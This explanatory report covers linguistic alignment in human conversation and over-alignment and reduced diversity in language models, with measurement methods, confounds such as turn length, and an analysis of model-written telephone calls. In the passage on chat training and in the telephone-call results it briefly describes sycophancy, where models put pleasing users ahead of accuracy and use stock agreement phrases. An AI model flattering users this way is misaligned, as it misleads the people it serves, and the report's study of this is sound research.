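# Over-alignment and reduced diversity in conversations with language models

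## How people align in conversation, and what it means to align too much

People who talk with each other tend to start talking alike. They pick up each other's words, reuse each other's sentence patterns and settle on shared names for things. Psycholinguists call this similarity linguistic alignment and the movement towards it convergence. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, align too, often more than a person would. Many of them also agree with users more readily than people do, and draw on a narrower range of words, conversational moves and opinions. AI researchers also use "alignment" to mean making a model follow instructions or respect human values. Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two senses in *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* This report uses only the linguistic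 sense.

Suppose someone tells a friend, "I'm thinking of quitting my job at the bakery. The early mornings are killing me." The friend might answer, "Didn't Marta offer you afternoons?" or "It makes total sense that you're thinking of quitting your job at the bakery when the early mornings are killing you. Your wellbeing has to come first." The second reply repeats the speaker's words and grammar, which is linguistic alignment, and endorses the plan, which is stance agreement. Its last sentence would suit almost anyone complaining about almost any job, and drawing on a small stock of such sentences makes replies less diverse.

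Echoing someone's words, agreeing with them and giving a generic answer often occur together, but they don't have to. "You'd be mad to quit your job at the bakery just because the early mornings are killing you" echoes nearly everything the other person said but disagrees. "Good, hand in your notice tomorrow" agrees without reusing any of their words. "Your wellbeing has to come first" echoes nothing but is what anyone would say. A count of repeated words therefore can't show on its own whether a model flatters its users or gives them all the same advice.

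### Words, grammar and meaning

Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, distinguish lexical alignment (repeating words), syntactic alignment (repeating grammatical constructions) and conceptual alignment (converging on meaning). These types can be hard to tell apart. In a Dutch experiment by Levelt and Kelter, people asked "At what time do you close?" tended to answer "At five o'clock", while those asked "What time do you close?" tended to answer "Five o'clock". They may have copied the grammatical construction or just the word "at".

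In 2000, Branigan and colleagues isolated grammar better with a picture game. Two players took turns describing cards, but one of them secretly worked for the experimenters and read from a script. The script might describe the same picture as a cowboy "offering the banana to the robber" or "offering the robber the banana". The real participant then described a new card. According to Knoeferle and colleagues, about 80% of these descriptions followed the grammar of the previous one when they used the same verb, and 65% did when the verb was different. So grammar carries over on its own, but it carries over more when a word does too. Researchers call this the lexical boost. It makes repeated grammar harder to measure in a transcript, because part of the count reflects repeated vocabulary.

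In the 1980s, Garrod and Anderson ran a maze game that shows people aligning on meaning. Two players in different rooms had to tell each other where they were in a maze. Some pairs ended up describing shapes, such as a "right turn indicator" or an "upside down T shape", while others counted along paths, as in "two along, two up". The two members of a pair came to use the same scheme, though they rarely discussed which one to use. They had aligned their situation models, which are mental pictures of the places, people, times and causes under discussion.

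People can share a situation model and still hold different opinions. To argue over the merits of the Conservative and Labour parties, two people must agree on which parties the names refer to and roughly what the parties stand for. This example comes from *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* (Pickering and Garrod, 2004), which set out the most influential explanation of why alignment happens.

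### Priming and social adjustment

Pickering and Garrod explain alignment as the result of automatic priming. *Why is conversation so easy?* (Garrod and Pickering, 2004) gives a shorter version of the argument, with speakers named Nicola and Harry. When Nicola says something to Harry, her sentence activates certain words, constructions and interpretations in his mind. These are still active when Harry replies, and because people use the same mental representations to understand and produce speech, he is more likely to use them. His reply then has the same effect on Nicola. Activation also spreads between levels, as the lexical boost suggests, so shared words and grammar lead towards a shared understanding of the topic.

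On this account, people don't need to decide to align or to work out what the other person is thinking. They repair misunderstandings by rephrasing or asking. They reason explicitly about each other's minds only as a last resort, as Pickering and Garrod (2006) explain in *Alignment as the Basis for Successful Communication*. Conversation takes less effort with alignment because each speaker reuses work the other has already done. The account also makes the strong prediction that dialogue should be highly repetitive.

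*Is alignment always the result of automatic priming?* (2004), a commentary in the same journal issue, objected that automatic processes leave much of dialogue unexplained. It called for an account with processes that are less automatic but not fully deliberate. Garrod and Pickering had already conceded part of this in their shorter article, where they allow that a speaker's goals can inhibit or promote alignment.

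The other main account, communication accommodation theory, starts from speakers' goals. The social psychologist Howard Giles began developing it in the 1970s, and it treats changes in speech as a way of managing social distance. People shift their speech towards that of a partner whose approval they want, and may shift it away from that of a partner they want to keep at a distance. Giles, Coupland and Coupland (1991), in *Communication, context, and consequence*, describe an experiment with people in Wales who were learning Welsh and cared about their national identity. A man with a very English accent asked them survey questions over headphones, and at one point challenged their reasons for learning a "dying language with a dismal future". The learners replied in broader Welsh accents than they had used to answer an earlier neutral question. Some used Welsh words, and one woman conjugated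 a rude Welsh verb into the microphone. Priming alone would have pulled their accents towards the questioner's.

The same chapter also reports that speakers adjust to how they believe their partner talks, which may differ from how the partner actually talks. In one study, a high-status and a low-status speaker began by sounding alike but drifted apart as they tried to converge. The low-status speaker sped up to match the fast, standard speech people expect of someone with high status, and the high-status speaker did the reverse. Priming doesn't easily explain this, since neither had heard the style they were moving towards.

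However, I don't think we have to choose between the theories, because a speaker can be primed and also have social aims. The difference between them matters more when one partner is a program. As Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) point out in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, a language model has no social motive for converging, though its words may still prime the person who reads them.

### How much people actually align

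Ordinary conversation is much less repetitive than the priming account would suggest. In *Divergence in Dialogue*, Healey, Purver and Howes (2014) analysed two collections of everyday British speech, one of about 6,600 turns with hand-checked parses and one of about 95,000 turns parsed automatically. They compared each turn with the partner's previous five turns. To measure how much overlap arises by chance, they also built fake conversations by alternating a person's real turns with turns drawn at random from elsewhere in the collection. They then adjusted for shared words, so that they would not count the lexical boost as shared grammar.

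After that adjustment, people repeated the grammar of their partner's last turn less than chance. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (a verbatim repeat), similarity was 0.024 below chance in the smaller collection and 0.011 below in the larger. These differences are small, but priming predicts that similarity will start above chance and decay over the following turns, whereas here it started below chance and rose towards it. People didn't repeat their own grammar above chance either. Word repetition in the larger collection was about 9%, only 3 percentage points higher than in the fake conversations.

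Healey and colleagues think the reason is that a useful reply has to build on what the partner said. In their example, a speaker mentions that it's "Eileen's anniversary as well today" and gets the answer "Oh bugger Eileen!" The reply repeats the name but uses it in a new construction and for a new purpose. They don't deny that priming exists in the laboratory, but they claim that the demands of responding usually outweigh it.

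*Alignment and task success in spoken dialogue* (Reitter and Moore, 2014) reports a seemingly opposite result, that partners whose dialogue shows more grammatical alignment do better at a joint task. Their earlier paper, *Predicting Success in Dialogue* (Reitter and Moore, 2007), examined such a link in 128 recordings of the Map Task, in which one person describes a route and another, with a slightly different map, tries to draw it. The error score is the area between the two routes. Repetition of words and grammar, together with the length of the dialogue, accounted for about 17% of the variation in that score, compared with 9% for length alone. Data from just the first five minutes accounted for 14%.

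Only long-term repetition of grammar was related to success. Reitter and Moore measured short-term priming as the extra chance of reusing a grammatical rule within seconds of its last use, and found no relation to success (p = 0.91). For long-term repetition, they checked whether rules in the second half of a dialogue had already appeared in its first half, using halves of unrelated dialogues as the control. Pairs with more long-term repetition drew better maps. This correlation doesn't prove that repetition helped, but success is unlikely to have caused most of it, because the players received no explicit sign of how well they were doing. The long-term measure also did not separate a speaker's own earlier grammar from the partner's, so some of the repetition it measured may be two people each sticking to their own habits.

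The two lines of work can be reconciled because they covered different timescales and settings. Healey's group studied the next few turns of open-ended talk, while the map study found its effect over minutes, in a task where both people repeatedly needed the same landmarks and directions. The setting matters even for short-term effects. In *Priming of Syntactic Rules in Task-Oriented Dialogue and Spontaneous Conversation*, Reitter, Moore and Keller (2006) found stronger priming between speakers in the Map Task than in telephone conversation.

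Neither study tracked similarity from turn to turn. Chen and colleagues did this for 500 calls from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between American strangers. They looked at function words, which are grammatical words such as pronouns, articles and negations that reflect style more than topic. Callers resembled their own partners slightly less than they resembled random people from other calls. Similarity between partners also tended to fall over the first ten turns analysed (p = 0.022), but the evidence for this is modest. The trend was only marginal after accounting for the random partners (p = 0.055), and 44% of calls showed the opposite trend. Many telephone turns are also just a few words long, which makes word proportions fluctuate widely.

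The roles people take in a conversation are a plausible explanation for the fall. Someone telling a story about a holiday says "I" and "we" and uses full sentences. A good listener says "you", asks short questions and murmurs "uh-huh". Matching the storyteller's style would mean giving up the listener's role. Chen and colleagues suggest that callers settle into such roles, and they cite work on joint problem solving in which similarity of words and grammar declined while similarity of meaning increased. On that view, partners can understand each other better because they have stopped sounding alike. The Switchboard analysis did not label who was narrating and who was listening, so this remains an interpretation.

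### When alignment is too much

Accommodation theory distinguishes partial, full and excessive convergence. A person who speaks 50 words a minute to a partner who speaks 100 can converge partly, by moving to 75, or fully, by moving to 100. Giles and colleagues say that a speaker who goes past the partner's level "hyperconverges". They also describe overaccommodation to older people, which some home-care assistants continue even when they have been trained not to. In *Communication Accommodation Theory*, Giles and Gardikiotis (2025) say that adjustment improves rapport and understanding when it is well judged and harms them when it is not.

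For language models, over-alignment more narrowly means showing more linguistic alignment than people do in the same or a comparable conversational position. The position matters because the right amount of alignment depends on the speaker's role, as the storyteller and the listener show. For example, a clerk reading back a booking reference can repeat far more than a dinner guest can without bothering anyone.

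Aligning more than humans do isn't necessarily a defect in a model, because human behaviour isn't optimal. Some of the unsuccessful pairs in the Map Task might have drawn better maps if they had settled on shared phrasing. But more alignment may not always help. Repetition rose again among some of the worst pairs, and Reitter and Moore guessed that "too much alignment (and too little risk-taking) is unhelpful". Showing that a model's extra repetition is a defect would take further evidence, for instance that users understand less, get worse advice or find the conversation tiresome.

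### Three levels of diversity

Diversity means the spread of outputs, and claims about it are hard to assess until one knows which outputs somebody compared.

- **Within one conversation:** how much the words, grammar and moves vary from turn to turn. A partner who opens every reply with praise and closes it with a question scores low.
- **Across repeated samples:** how much the replies differ when the same model receives the same prompt again. Models usually pick words partly at random, so two runs can differ. Mayor and colleagues mention a possible "correct answer effect", in which a model treats a question of opinion as if it had one right answer and hardly varies at all.
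- **Across simulated people or models:** whether a hundred invented survey respondents, with different ages and jobs, hold different views, or whether models from different companies give different answers.

A model could write a telephone call full of jokes and digressions, then write nearly the same call two hundred times. Diversity would be high within each call and almost zero across them. A model that only echoed its users would produce highly varied text across a million conversations, because the users vary, but would add nothing new to any of them.

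### How a chat model is made

Developers usually build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous amount of text. The pretrained model continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in a worksheet. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on examples of requests and good responses, often including whole dialogues, so that it responds as an assistant. Vicuna 13B, one of the models that Mayor and colleagues tested, is Meta's Llama 2 13B with further training on chat conversations. In preference training, people, or a model standing in for them, compare two or more replies to the same prompt and pick the best. Often a second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score replies, and the developers adjust the chat model to make high-scoring replies more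 likely. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly.

A model that has gone through the later stages is a chat-tuned model, though papers often write "instruction-tuned" whether or not preference training was involved. The different stages suggest different causes of over-alignment and reduced diversity. Predicting text from context can favour words that already appear in that context. Preference training can favour agreement, including sycophancy, which puts pleasing the user ahead of accuracy, and can also concentrate a model's replies on a few safe ones. Where a developer releases both the pretrained model and its chat-tuned version, researchers can give both the same conversation and see which habits were present before chat training.

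## How alignment is measured in transcripts

Most researchers who measure alignment compare each turn in a transcript with the other speaker's previous turn. They may compare length, words, word classes, grammar or meaning, and a result for one need not hold for another. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) gives an example from real conversations between adults and children. The older the children were, the less the speakers repeated the words of each other's last turn, but the more they repeated its sequence of word classes, such as article, adjective, noun.

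### The ALIGN package

*ALIGN* (Duran, Paxton and Fusaroli, 2019) presents a free Python package that scores the similarity of words, grammar and meaning. The package takes a transcript with one turn per row, labelled by speaker. It removes punctuation and fillers such as "um", merges consecutive turns by the same person, and can reduce words to their dictionary forms, so that "dogs" counts as a repeat of "dog". It then tags every word with its part of speech.

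To compare words, ALIGN cuts each turn into overlapping sequences, usually pairs or triples. In the authors' example, from a discussion of whether marijuana should be legal, one person says "I think it should" and the other asks "Why do you think it should be legalized". The first turn contains three word pairs ("I think", "think it", "it should") and the second contains seven. They share two pairs. ALIGN treats each turn's counts as a vector and takes the cosine of the angle between them. When no pair occurs twice in a turn, the cosine is the number of shared pairs divided by the square root of the product of the two totals, which here is 2/√(3 × 7), or about 0.44. Word triples give 1/√(2 × 6), or about 0.29. The score runs from 0, when the turns share no sequences, to 1, when they contain the same sequences in the same proportions.

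The grammar score applies the same calculation to the part-of-speech tags. By default, it excludes tag sequences whose words also match, which keeps the lexical boost out of the count. The two turns above score 0 for grammar because the only tag pairs they share come from the repeated words "think it" and "it should". The tagger can also make mistakes. In the same example, it labels "I" as a foreign word in some turns and as a list marker in another, so "I think" and "I feel" could count as different constructions.

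To compare meaning, ALIGN uses word2vec, a Google algorithm that assigns each word a position in a space with many dimensions, so that words used in similar contexts are close together. ALIGN adds up the positions of the words in each turn and takes the cosine between the two sums, which can range from −1 to 1. The two turns above score 0.55. A word score of 0.55 would be very high, but the two kinds of score aren't comparable. Across the seven exchanges in the paper's example, meaning scores range from 0.39 to 0.88, while word-pair scores range from 0 to 0.44.

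A high meaning score also doesn't show that two people agree. "Legalising it would be a wonderful idea" and "legalising it would be a terrible idea" would score as similar, because they share most of their words and "wonderful" and "terrible" turn up in similar contexts. Adding the positions together also discards word order. The score therefore measures shared topic more than stance or the shared situation models that the maze players built.

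Researchers can set ALIGN to drop short turns. Mayor and colleagues used it to compare human telephone calls with calls written by models, and removed turns of fewer than three words. This excludes listener responses such as "uh-huh" and "oh really", which repeat almost nothing the other speaker said. Such turns are very common in human calls, while most of the models wrote much longer ones, so the cut-off probably raises the human scores and makes any excess alignment in the models look smaller.

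### Style matching

Language style matching compares how often two people use function words. Ireland and colleagues (2011) used it to test whether romantic partners who talk alike are more interested in each other and stay together longer. They counted nine categories, including pronouns, articles, prepositions and negations. Language Log's *Little words* (2011) explains the calculation. For each category, a and b are the percentages of the two people's words that belong to it, and the score is

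1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

with 0.0001 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The final score is the average over the nine categories. If prepositions make up 6% of one person's words and 4% of the other's, they score 1 − 2/10, or 0.80, on that category.

In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) apply the formula to single turns and use it to compare turn length as well as function words. A 14-word turn followed by a 53-word reply scores 1 − 39/67, or about 0.42. These are roughly the average turn lengths that Mayor and colleagues found in human telephone calls and in one set of calls written by GPT-4.

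The score is less reliable for single turns than for whole conversations. Ireland's group computed one score per speed date, from everything the two people said. A single turn may have only ten words, so a category can easily be missing by chance. If only one of two consecutive turns contains a negation, the score for negations is 0. If neither does, the original formula gives a perfect 1, although neither speaker has matched the other. With short turns, the average mostly reflects which categories happened to appear.

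Similar-looking scores can also have very different scales. Suppose negations make up 3% of one person's words and 1% of the other's. Style matching gives 0.50. Chen and colleagues score individual categories by subtracting the difference from 1, which gives 0.98 for the same two people. Both formulas are reasonable, but a gap of 0.02 between two groups would be trivial on the first scale and large on the second.

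### Word overlap

A simpler measure is the share of words in a reply that also appear in the turn before it. If w(t) is the set of different words in the reply and w(t−1) is the set in the previous turn, the formula is

|w(t) ∩ w(t−1)| / |w(t)|

Suppose someone says "I missed the last train home" and the reply is "The last train home is always late." The reply has seven different words, and four of them also appear in the first message, so the overlap is 4/7, or 0.57.

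Blevins and colleagues call this measure "token novelty" and describe it as the percentage of words that are new, so a lower figure would mean more alignment. But their printed formula, shown above, gives the share of words that are repeated. In the train example, the formula gives 0.57, while the novelty they describe would be 0.43. Low values also mean convergence in their charts, so they probably left "1 −" out of the formula. *Attribution and Alignment* (2023) gives the same formula under the more accurate name "vocabulary overlap".

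That paper also counts repeated phrases and compares how often each one occurs in the conversation with how often it occurs in general. A phrase that is common in the conversation but rare elsewhere is better evidence that the speakers have developed a shared routine. For example, "you know" could recur in any conversation, while "the blue one with the handle" is more likely to be something two people have settled on together.

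### Grammar rules

ALIGN's tag sequences capture only adjacent words. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) instead uses a parser, a program that works out a sentence's structure and represents it as a tree. The tree for "The reader reviewed the paper" uses three rules: a sentence can consist of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, a noun phrase of an article and a noun, and a verb phrase of a past-tense verb and a noun phrase. "A nurse called a doctor" uses the same three rules but has no words in common with the first sentence.

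For each rule in the previous turn, Eberstadt records whether the reply uses it at least once. Eberstadt excludes rules that have only one part or occur only once in the human turns, which leaves 1,405 of 10,887. Rules can match across longer distances than tag sequences can. For example, "The reader who had missed the deadline reviewed the paper" still consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, despite the extra words between "reader" and "reviewed".

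Some grammar rules appear in almost every complete sentence, so a match on one of them is weak evidence of alignment. The measure also depends on the parser, and Eberstadt did not check the parser's accuracy on conversation or on text written by models. If the parser handles the fragments and false starts of human talk badly, the measure could miss grammar that people do repeat.

### The directional score

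Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, use a score that treats the two speakers differently. They ask whether a feature in one person's turn makes the same feature more likely in the other person's reply. The score is

P(reply has the feature | previous turn has it) − P(reply has the feature)

Suppose a user writes 200 turns to a model, and 50 of them contain a negation such as "not" or "never". The model uses a negation in 30 of its 50 replies to those turns, and in 70 of its 200 replies overall. The score is 30/50 − 70/200 = 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25, so the model's rate of negation is 25 percentage points higher after the user has negated than it is overall. A score of 0 would mean that the user's negations made no difference, and a negative score would mean that the model negated less often after the user did.

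The feature being compared is usually a category of words, so the two speakers need not use the same word. In the film *The Getaway*, one character says "At least you were outside" and the other answers "It doesn't make much difference where you are". This counts as a match because "least" and "much" are both quantifiers.

Earlier researchers used a correlation, which also goes up when neither turn has the feature and goes down when only the reply has it. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee argue that this measure makes little sense for conversation. For example, the question "What?" has no article, but an answer with an article wouldn't be a failure to adapt.

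*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) applies the score to real chats between users and ChatGPT, for function words and for the 100 most frequent nouns in each collection. Where possible, the list includes only nouns that have a synonym, so repeating one reflects a choice. For example, a person who says "the car" after someone else has said it could have said "the automobile".

### What to compare a score with

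Any two passages of English have something in common, so none of these scores can show over-alignment by itself. Researchers compare the scores with one of three baselines.

The *unrelated-partner baseline* is the similarity between turns from different conversations. Comparing real conversations with this baseline rules out similarity that arises only because two people speak the same language, or because everyone talks that way in that kind of conversation. Duran and colleagues build the baseline by interleaving one person's side of a conversation with that of someone they never spoke to. They keep the turns in their original order, since people talk differently at the start of a conversation than at the end, and they pair only people who had the same kind of task.

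Researchers can replace either the reply or the turn before it. Blevins and colleagues replace the model's reply with a random utterance from the same collection of human dialogue. If the model's reply scores higher than that utterance, the model may have adapted to its partner, or it may just write in a way that resembles most turns, for instance by using full sentences with plenty of common words. Eberstadt keeps the model's reply and replaces the turn before it, so the reply has the same length and style in both comparisons. This is the better test of whether the model responded to this particular partner.

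Chen and colleagues use the unrelated partner in a *within-versus-between design*. For each turn, they measure its similarity to the real partner's previous turn and to a random turn by a partner in some other conversation. They then fit a regression:

similarity = β0 + β1 × own + β2 × turn + β3 × own × turn + conversation effect + error

"Own" is 1 for the real partner and 0 for the stranger, and "turn" is the position in the conversation, measured from the average position. β1 is the gap in similarity between the real partner and the stranger, which was slightly negative (−0.031) for the Switchboard calls. β2 shows whether similarity to strangers changes over the conversation, and β3 shows whether the gap grows or shrinks with each turn.

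Drawing strangers at random adds noise. Chen and colleagues ran two versions of this analysis on the same GPT-4o chats, with different random draws. The p-value for β3 on the user's side was 0.056 in one and 0.003 in the other, so a reader who saw only one could have misjudged the strength of the evidence. They then repeated the second analysis with ten sets of draws, and β3 was positive and significant each time.

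The *matched human baseline* is the reply a person gave at the point where researchers inserted the model's reply. Both replies follow the same human turn, on the same topic and in the same role. If that turn is a question that calls for a repeated word, it does so for both the person and the model. Comparing the model's reply with this baseline is therefore the most direct test of over-alignment as defined above.

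The comparison needs many positions to be informative, because each has only one human reply and someone else might have echoed more or less. The conversation can also stop making sense after the first replacement, because the model's later replies take its own earlier ones into account while the other speaker is still answering what the original person said.

The third option is a *separate human corpus*, such as a collection of telephone calls to compare with model-written calls. It shows how much people usually align in a comparable setting, and it works for real chats between users and models, where there is no human reply to compare. However, the two collections can differ in many other ways. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4o chats with Switchboard calls. User messages in the chats averaged 324 words or word pieces, compared with 18 for a telephone turn, and even turns from unrelated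 chats were much more alike than turns from unrelated calls (about 0.55 versus 0.24). They therefore compared only the direction of the effects, not their size.

Comparisons between separate collections of human and model conversations are more reliable when the collections are similar. Blevins includes human technical-support chats because people often ask ChatGPT for technical help. Mayor and colleagues told models to write telephone calls on the same topics as the real ones, between people of the same age, gender and education. Neither approach removes every difference between the collections, so these comparisons are still weaker evidence than comparing two replies to the same turn.

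### Shared topic

Two people discussing a tax return will both say "tax", "return" and "deadline", whether or not either has adapted to the other. Comparing one of them with an unrelated partner who was talking about football doesn't separate adaptation from shared topic. Eberstadt warns that a model's grammar may match the real previous turn better than a random one partly because the reply and the real turn share a topic, and some constructions are more common with some topics. Chen and colleagues did not match strangers on topic either.

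Counting only function words reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For example, people giving instructions often say "you", and both speakers' language can change together between stages of a task.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee tested how much of the alignment in about 220,000 exchanges from film scripts topic could explain. They compared each turn with the reply one exchange later instead of the immediate reply. The later reply was probably still on the same topic, so if topic explained the alignment, the score should have stayed about the same. It fell for all nine categories of function words, sometimes sharply. It also fell when they shuffled the order of each character's turns within a conversation. This is good evidence of an immediate effect, though a later reply is somewhat more likely to have changed topic.

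Topic causes another problem when researchers pool conversations. Suppose half the chats are complaints about broken software, in which both sides keep saying "doesn't" and "can't", and the other half are requests for poems. Across the collection, a negation from the user would predict a negation from the model even if the model never responded to the user's negations within any chat. Calculating the score separately for each pair of speakers, as Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee did, avoids this problem but requires long conversations. They left out pairs with fewer than ten examples of a feature.

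### Turn length

Long turns tend to get long replies, and a longer turn is more likely to contain any given feature. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, point out that this alone would make people appear to coordinate on any feature, even the use of words whose second letter is "r".

They reanalysed 51,498 utterances from US Supreme Court hearings and over 30,000 from discussions between Wikipedia editors. For each of eight categories of function words, they measured how much knowing whether a turn contains the category helps predict whether the reply does. They then repeated this with reply length held constant. In the court data, coordination on articles fell to about a fifth, and coordination on impersonal pronouns to about a seventh. For five of the eight categories, the judges' apparent coordination with the lawyers practically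 disappeared. Some coordination remained, and in at least one of the collections the topic couldn't explain it, but matching of length accounted for most of what earlier work had taken for matching of style.

Differences in length are a serious concern for studies of language models, whose turns are often several times as long as a person's. Length can lower some measures and raise others. Suppose a user writes 14 different words and a model repeats them all, in the same order, within a reply of 53 different words. The word overlap is only 14/53, or 0.26. A cosine based on single words gives √(14/53), or 0.51. In this case the cosine only partly corrects for the difference in length, although Duran and colleagues say that it controls for such differences. The grammar-rule measure could reach 100%, since it checks only whether each of the user's rules appears somewhere in the reply.

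Long replies are a problem for the directional score too. A reply of several hundred words will almost certainly contain an article, whatever the user wrote. If the model uses articles in 98% of its replies, its score for articles can't exceed 0.02.

One remedy is to compare only replies of similar length. When Eberstadt did this, the difference between pretrained and chat-tuned models reversed. However, reply length is also part of a model's behavior, so adjusting for it changes what is measured. The adjusted figure measures how strongly a model tends to reuse grammar in a given amount of text, while the unadjusted figure measures how much repetition the user sees.

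### How common the feature is

Speakers share common words and constructions by chance far more often than rare ones. Comparing a speaker with an unrelated partner gives a rough estimate of this chance overlap. The directional score corrects for it by subtracting the overall rate at which replies contain the feature, but scores for different features or different speakers are still not fully comparable.

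In the negation example, 150 of the user's turns had no negation, and the model used one in 40 of its replies to them (27%). A negation from the user therefore raised the model's rate by 33 percentage points, from 27% to 60%. The score was only 0.25 because the overall rate includes the replies to turns with a negation. In general, the score equals the rise multiplied by the share of previous turns that lack the feature, here 0.33 × 0.75.

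If the user had negated in 150 of the 200 turns, and the model had responded to turns with and without a negation at the same two rates as before, the score would be 0.33 × 0.25, or about 0.08. That is a third of the earlier score, though the model would be just as responsive. Users reply to long turns that contain most features, while models reply to short turns that contain fewer, so a user who was as responsive as the model would tend to get a lower score.

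### Who moved

Style matching is symmetric, so swapping the two speakers doesn't change the score. If personal pronouns make up 10% of both the user's words and the model's, the score is 1, whether the model moved towards the user, the user moved towards the model, or both wrote that way from the start. *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* raises this last possibility for people, who may already be similar before they meet. *Mark My Words!* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais, 2011) makes the same point about Twitter, where people tend to talk to others who are already like them.

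The directional score handles existing similarity better because it compares a speaker's replies with their own usual rate. Someone who always uses many pronouns does not score higher for using them after a partner does.

The within-versus-between design can also make users appear to adapt when only the model has. If a user constantly writes "I" and the model picks up the habit, the user's next turn will resemble the model's last reply more than it resembles a reply from another conversation, even though the user hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues therefore measure both directions in the same chats, comparing user turns with the model's previous replies and model replies with the user's previous turns. They say that this resolves the problem, but a user who never changed would still get a positive β1. Changes over time are more informative. If the model's similarity to the user stays level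 while the user's similarity to the model keeps growing, the user has probably adapted.

Two correct measurements of change over time can seem to contradict each other. The directional score measures how strongly each turn affects the next, while the within-versus-between design can track how similar the speakers have become. As Blevins notes, a person who responds to a partner equally strongly in every turn can still grow more similar to them over a conversation, just as a car driving at a constant speed gets further down the road.

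## Telephone calls written by models compared with real ones

Mayor and colleagues had models write both sides of telephone calls and compared the results with real calls. Most of the model-written calls scored higher for alignment than the real ones, and they followed a much narrower range of patterns. The evidence for the narrower range is stronger, because the models with high alignment scores also wrote far longer turns than people do, and length alone can raise the scores.

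### Six collections of invented calls

The real calls came from Switchboard, where each pair of callers had a set topic, such as food and cooking. Mayor and colleagues sampled 200 of them and had models write six collections of 200 matching calls each. GPT-4 wrote two (GPT4-1 and GPT4-2), Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two (Claude-1 and Claude-2), and the smaller open models Vicuna and Wayfarer wrote one each. Wayfarer is Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with further training on role-play.

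The researchers matched each call's topic and speakers to a real call, and told the model to make the call last 50 turns and not end it too early. The GPT4-1 collection used only these instructions, and its calls had very thin openings and closings. For the other five collections, the researchers therefore also asked for greetings, introductions, small talk and a polite goodbye. They told the models to use "okay", "oh" and "uh-huh" to sound natural in four of these collections, and to vary the format of turns instead in the fifth, Claude-1.

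GPT-4 and Claude wrote one turn per request. Each request contained the call so far and the details of the next speaker. Vicuna and Wayfarer kept producing several turns at a time, so they wrote each call all at once.

### The alignment scores

Mayor and colleagues used ALIGN to score alignment in ten successive pairs of turns, starting where the callers reached the topic. They averaged the first five pairs and the last five separately to see whether alignment grew. In the first five pairs, GPT4-1's calls scored 0.80 for meaning, 0.28 for grammar and 0.08 for words, compared with 0.57, 0.16 and 0.03 for human calls. In the last five, GPT4-1's scores rose to 0.83, 0.33 and 0.10, while the human scores for meaning and grammar fell to 0.55 and 0.14.

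GPT4-2 and both Claude collections also scored higher than people for meaning and grammar, and these scores rose during the call. Their word scores were only slightly higher than people's and did not clearly rise. Vicuna and Wayfarer scored close to the human calls on every measure, though Vicuna's early grammar score was slightly lower than the human score.

Mayor and colleagues suggest that an exaggerated preference for agreement may explain the high scores. In GPT4-1, 24% of turns opened with "absolutely", and another 7.5% used "I couldn't agree more". All the models also asked more questions than people did. Stock phrases and frequent questions can raise the scores even when neither speaker adapts to the other. If both callers open with "Absolutely" and finish with a question, each turn will share words and grammar with the one before.

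### Longer turns get higher scores

Mayor and colleagues report turn length and alignment separately and do not compare them across the collections. The table below puts their figures side by side. The turn lengths are for the main part of the call, and the alignment scores are for the early pairs of turns.

| Calls | How the model wrote them | Words per turn | Meaning | Grammar | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
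| People (Switchboard) | – | 14.0 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Vicuna | all at once | 16.7 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Wayfarer | all at once | 19.1 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| GPT4-1 | turn by turn | 52.7 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| GPT4-2 | turn by turn | 56.4 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Claude-2 | turn by turn | 78.3 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Claude-1 | turn by turn | 83.6 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The meaning score rises almost in step with turn length (the correlation across the seven rows is 0.96), as does the grammar score, but the word score doesn't.

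Longer turns could raise the meaning score because ALIGN adds up the positions of all the words in a turn. The total for a short turn depends heavily on its few words, while in a long turn the peculiarities of individual words tend to cancel out and leave the general topic, which both speakers share.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the position of each word combines a component that all words on the topic share with a random component of its own. The expected score for two turns of n words each is then about

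n / (n + k)

where k is larger when the words on a topic are more scattered. For the human calls, with 14 words per turn and a score of 0.57, k comes to about 10.5. Using the same k, the formula predicts 0.83 for GPT4-1 and 0.89 for Claude-1, while their actual scores were 0.80 and 0.83. All six model collections scored slightly lower than the formula predicts, by 0.02 to 0.06.

The formula is crude because it assumes that all turns are equally long, whereas human turns range from "yeah" to whole anecdotes, and ALIGN drops the shortest ones. If human turns are assumed to average 20 words to allow for this, the predictions for GPT-4 and Claude come within 0.03 of their actual scores. The high meaning scores are therefore weak evidence that models stay closer than people do to what their partner has just said, though this doesn't prove that length caused the difference. A better test would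 be to cut the models' turns to human length and score them again.

Length might also explain why the scores rose during the call. GPT4-1's turns averaged 3 words in the opening and 53 in the main part, so they may still have been getting longer when the callers reached the topic. By the same formula, an increase from 42 to 51 words would raise the meaning score from 0.80 to 0.83. Mayor and colleagues don't give turn lengths for the early and late pairs, so this is a guess.

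Word repetition is harder to attribute to length. GPT4-1 and GPT4-2 wrote turns of similar length, but GPT4-1's word score was twice as high. Its stock phrases of agreement may be one reason.

### One model writing both speakers

The two collections with human-like scores were the only two that a model wrote all at once. They also came from different models than the other four, so the table can't separate the effects of length, model and procedure.

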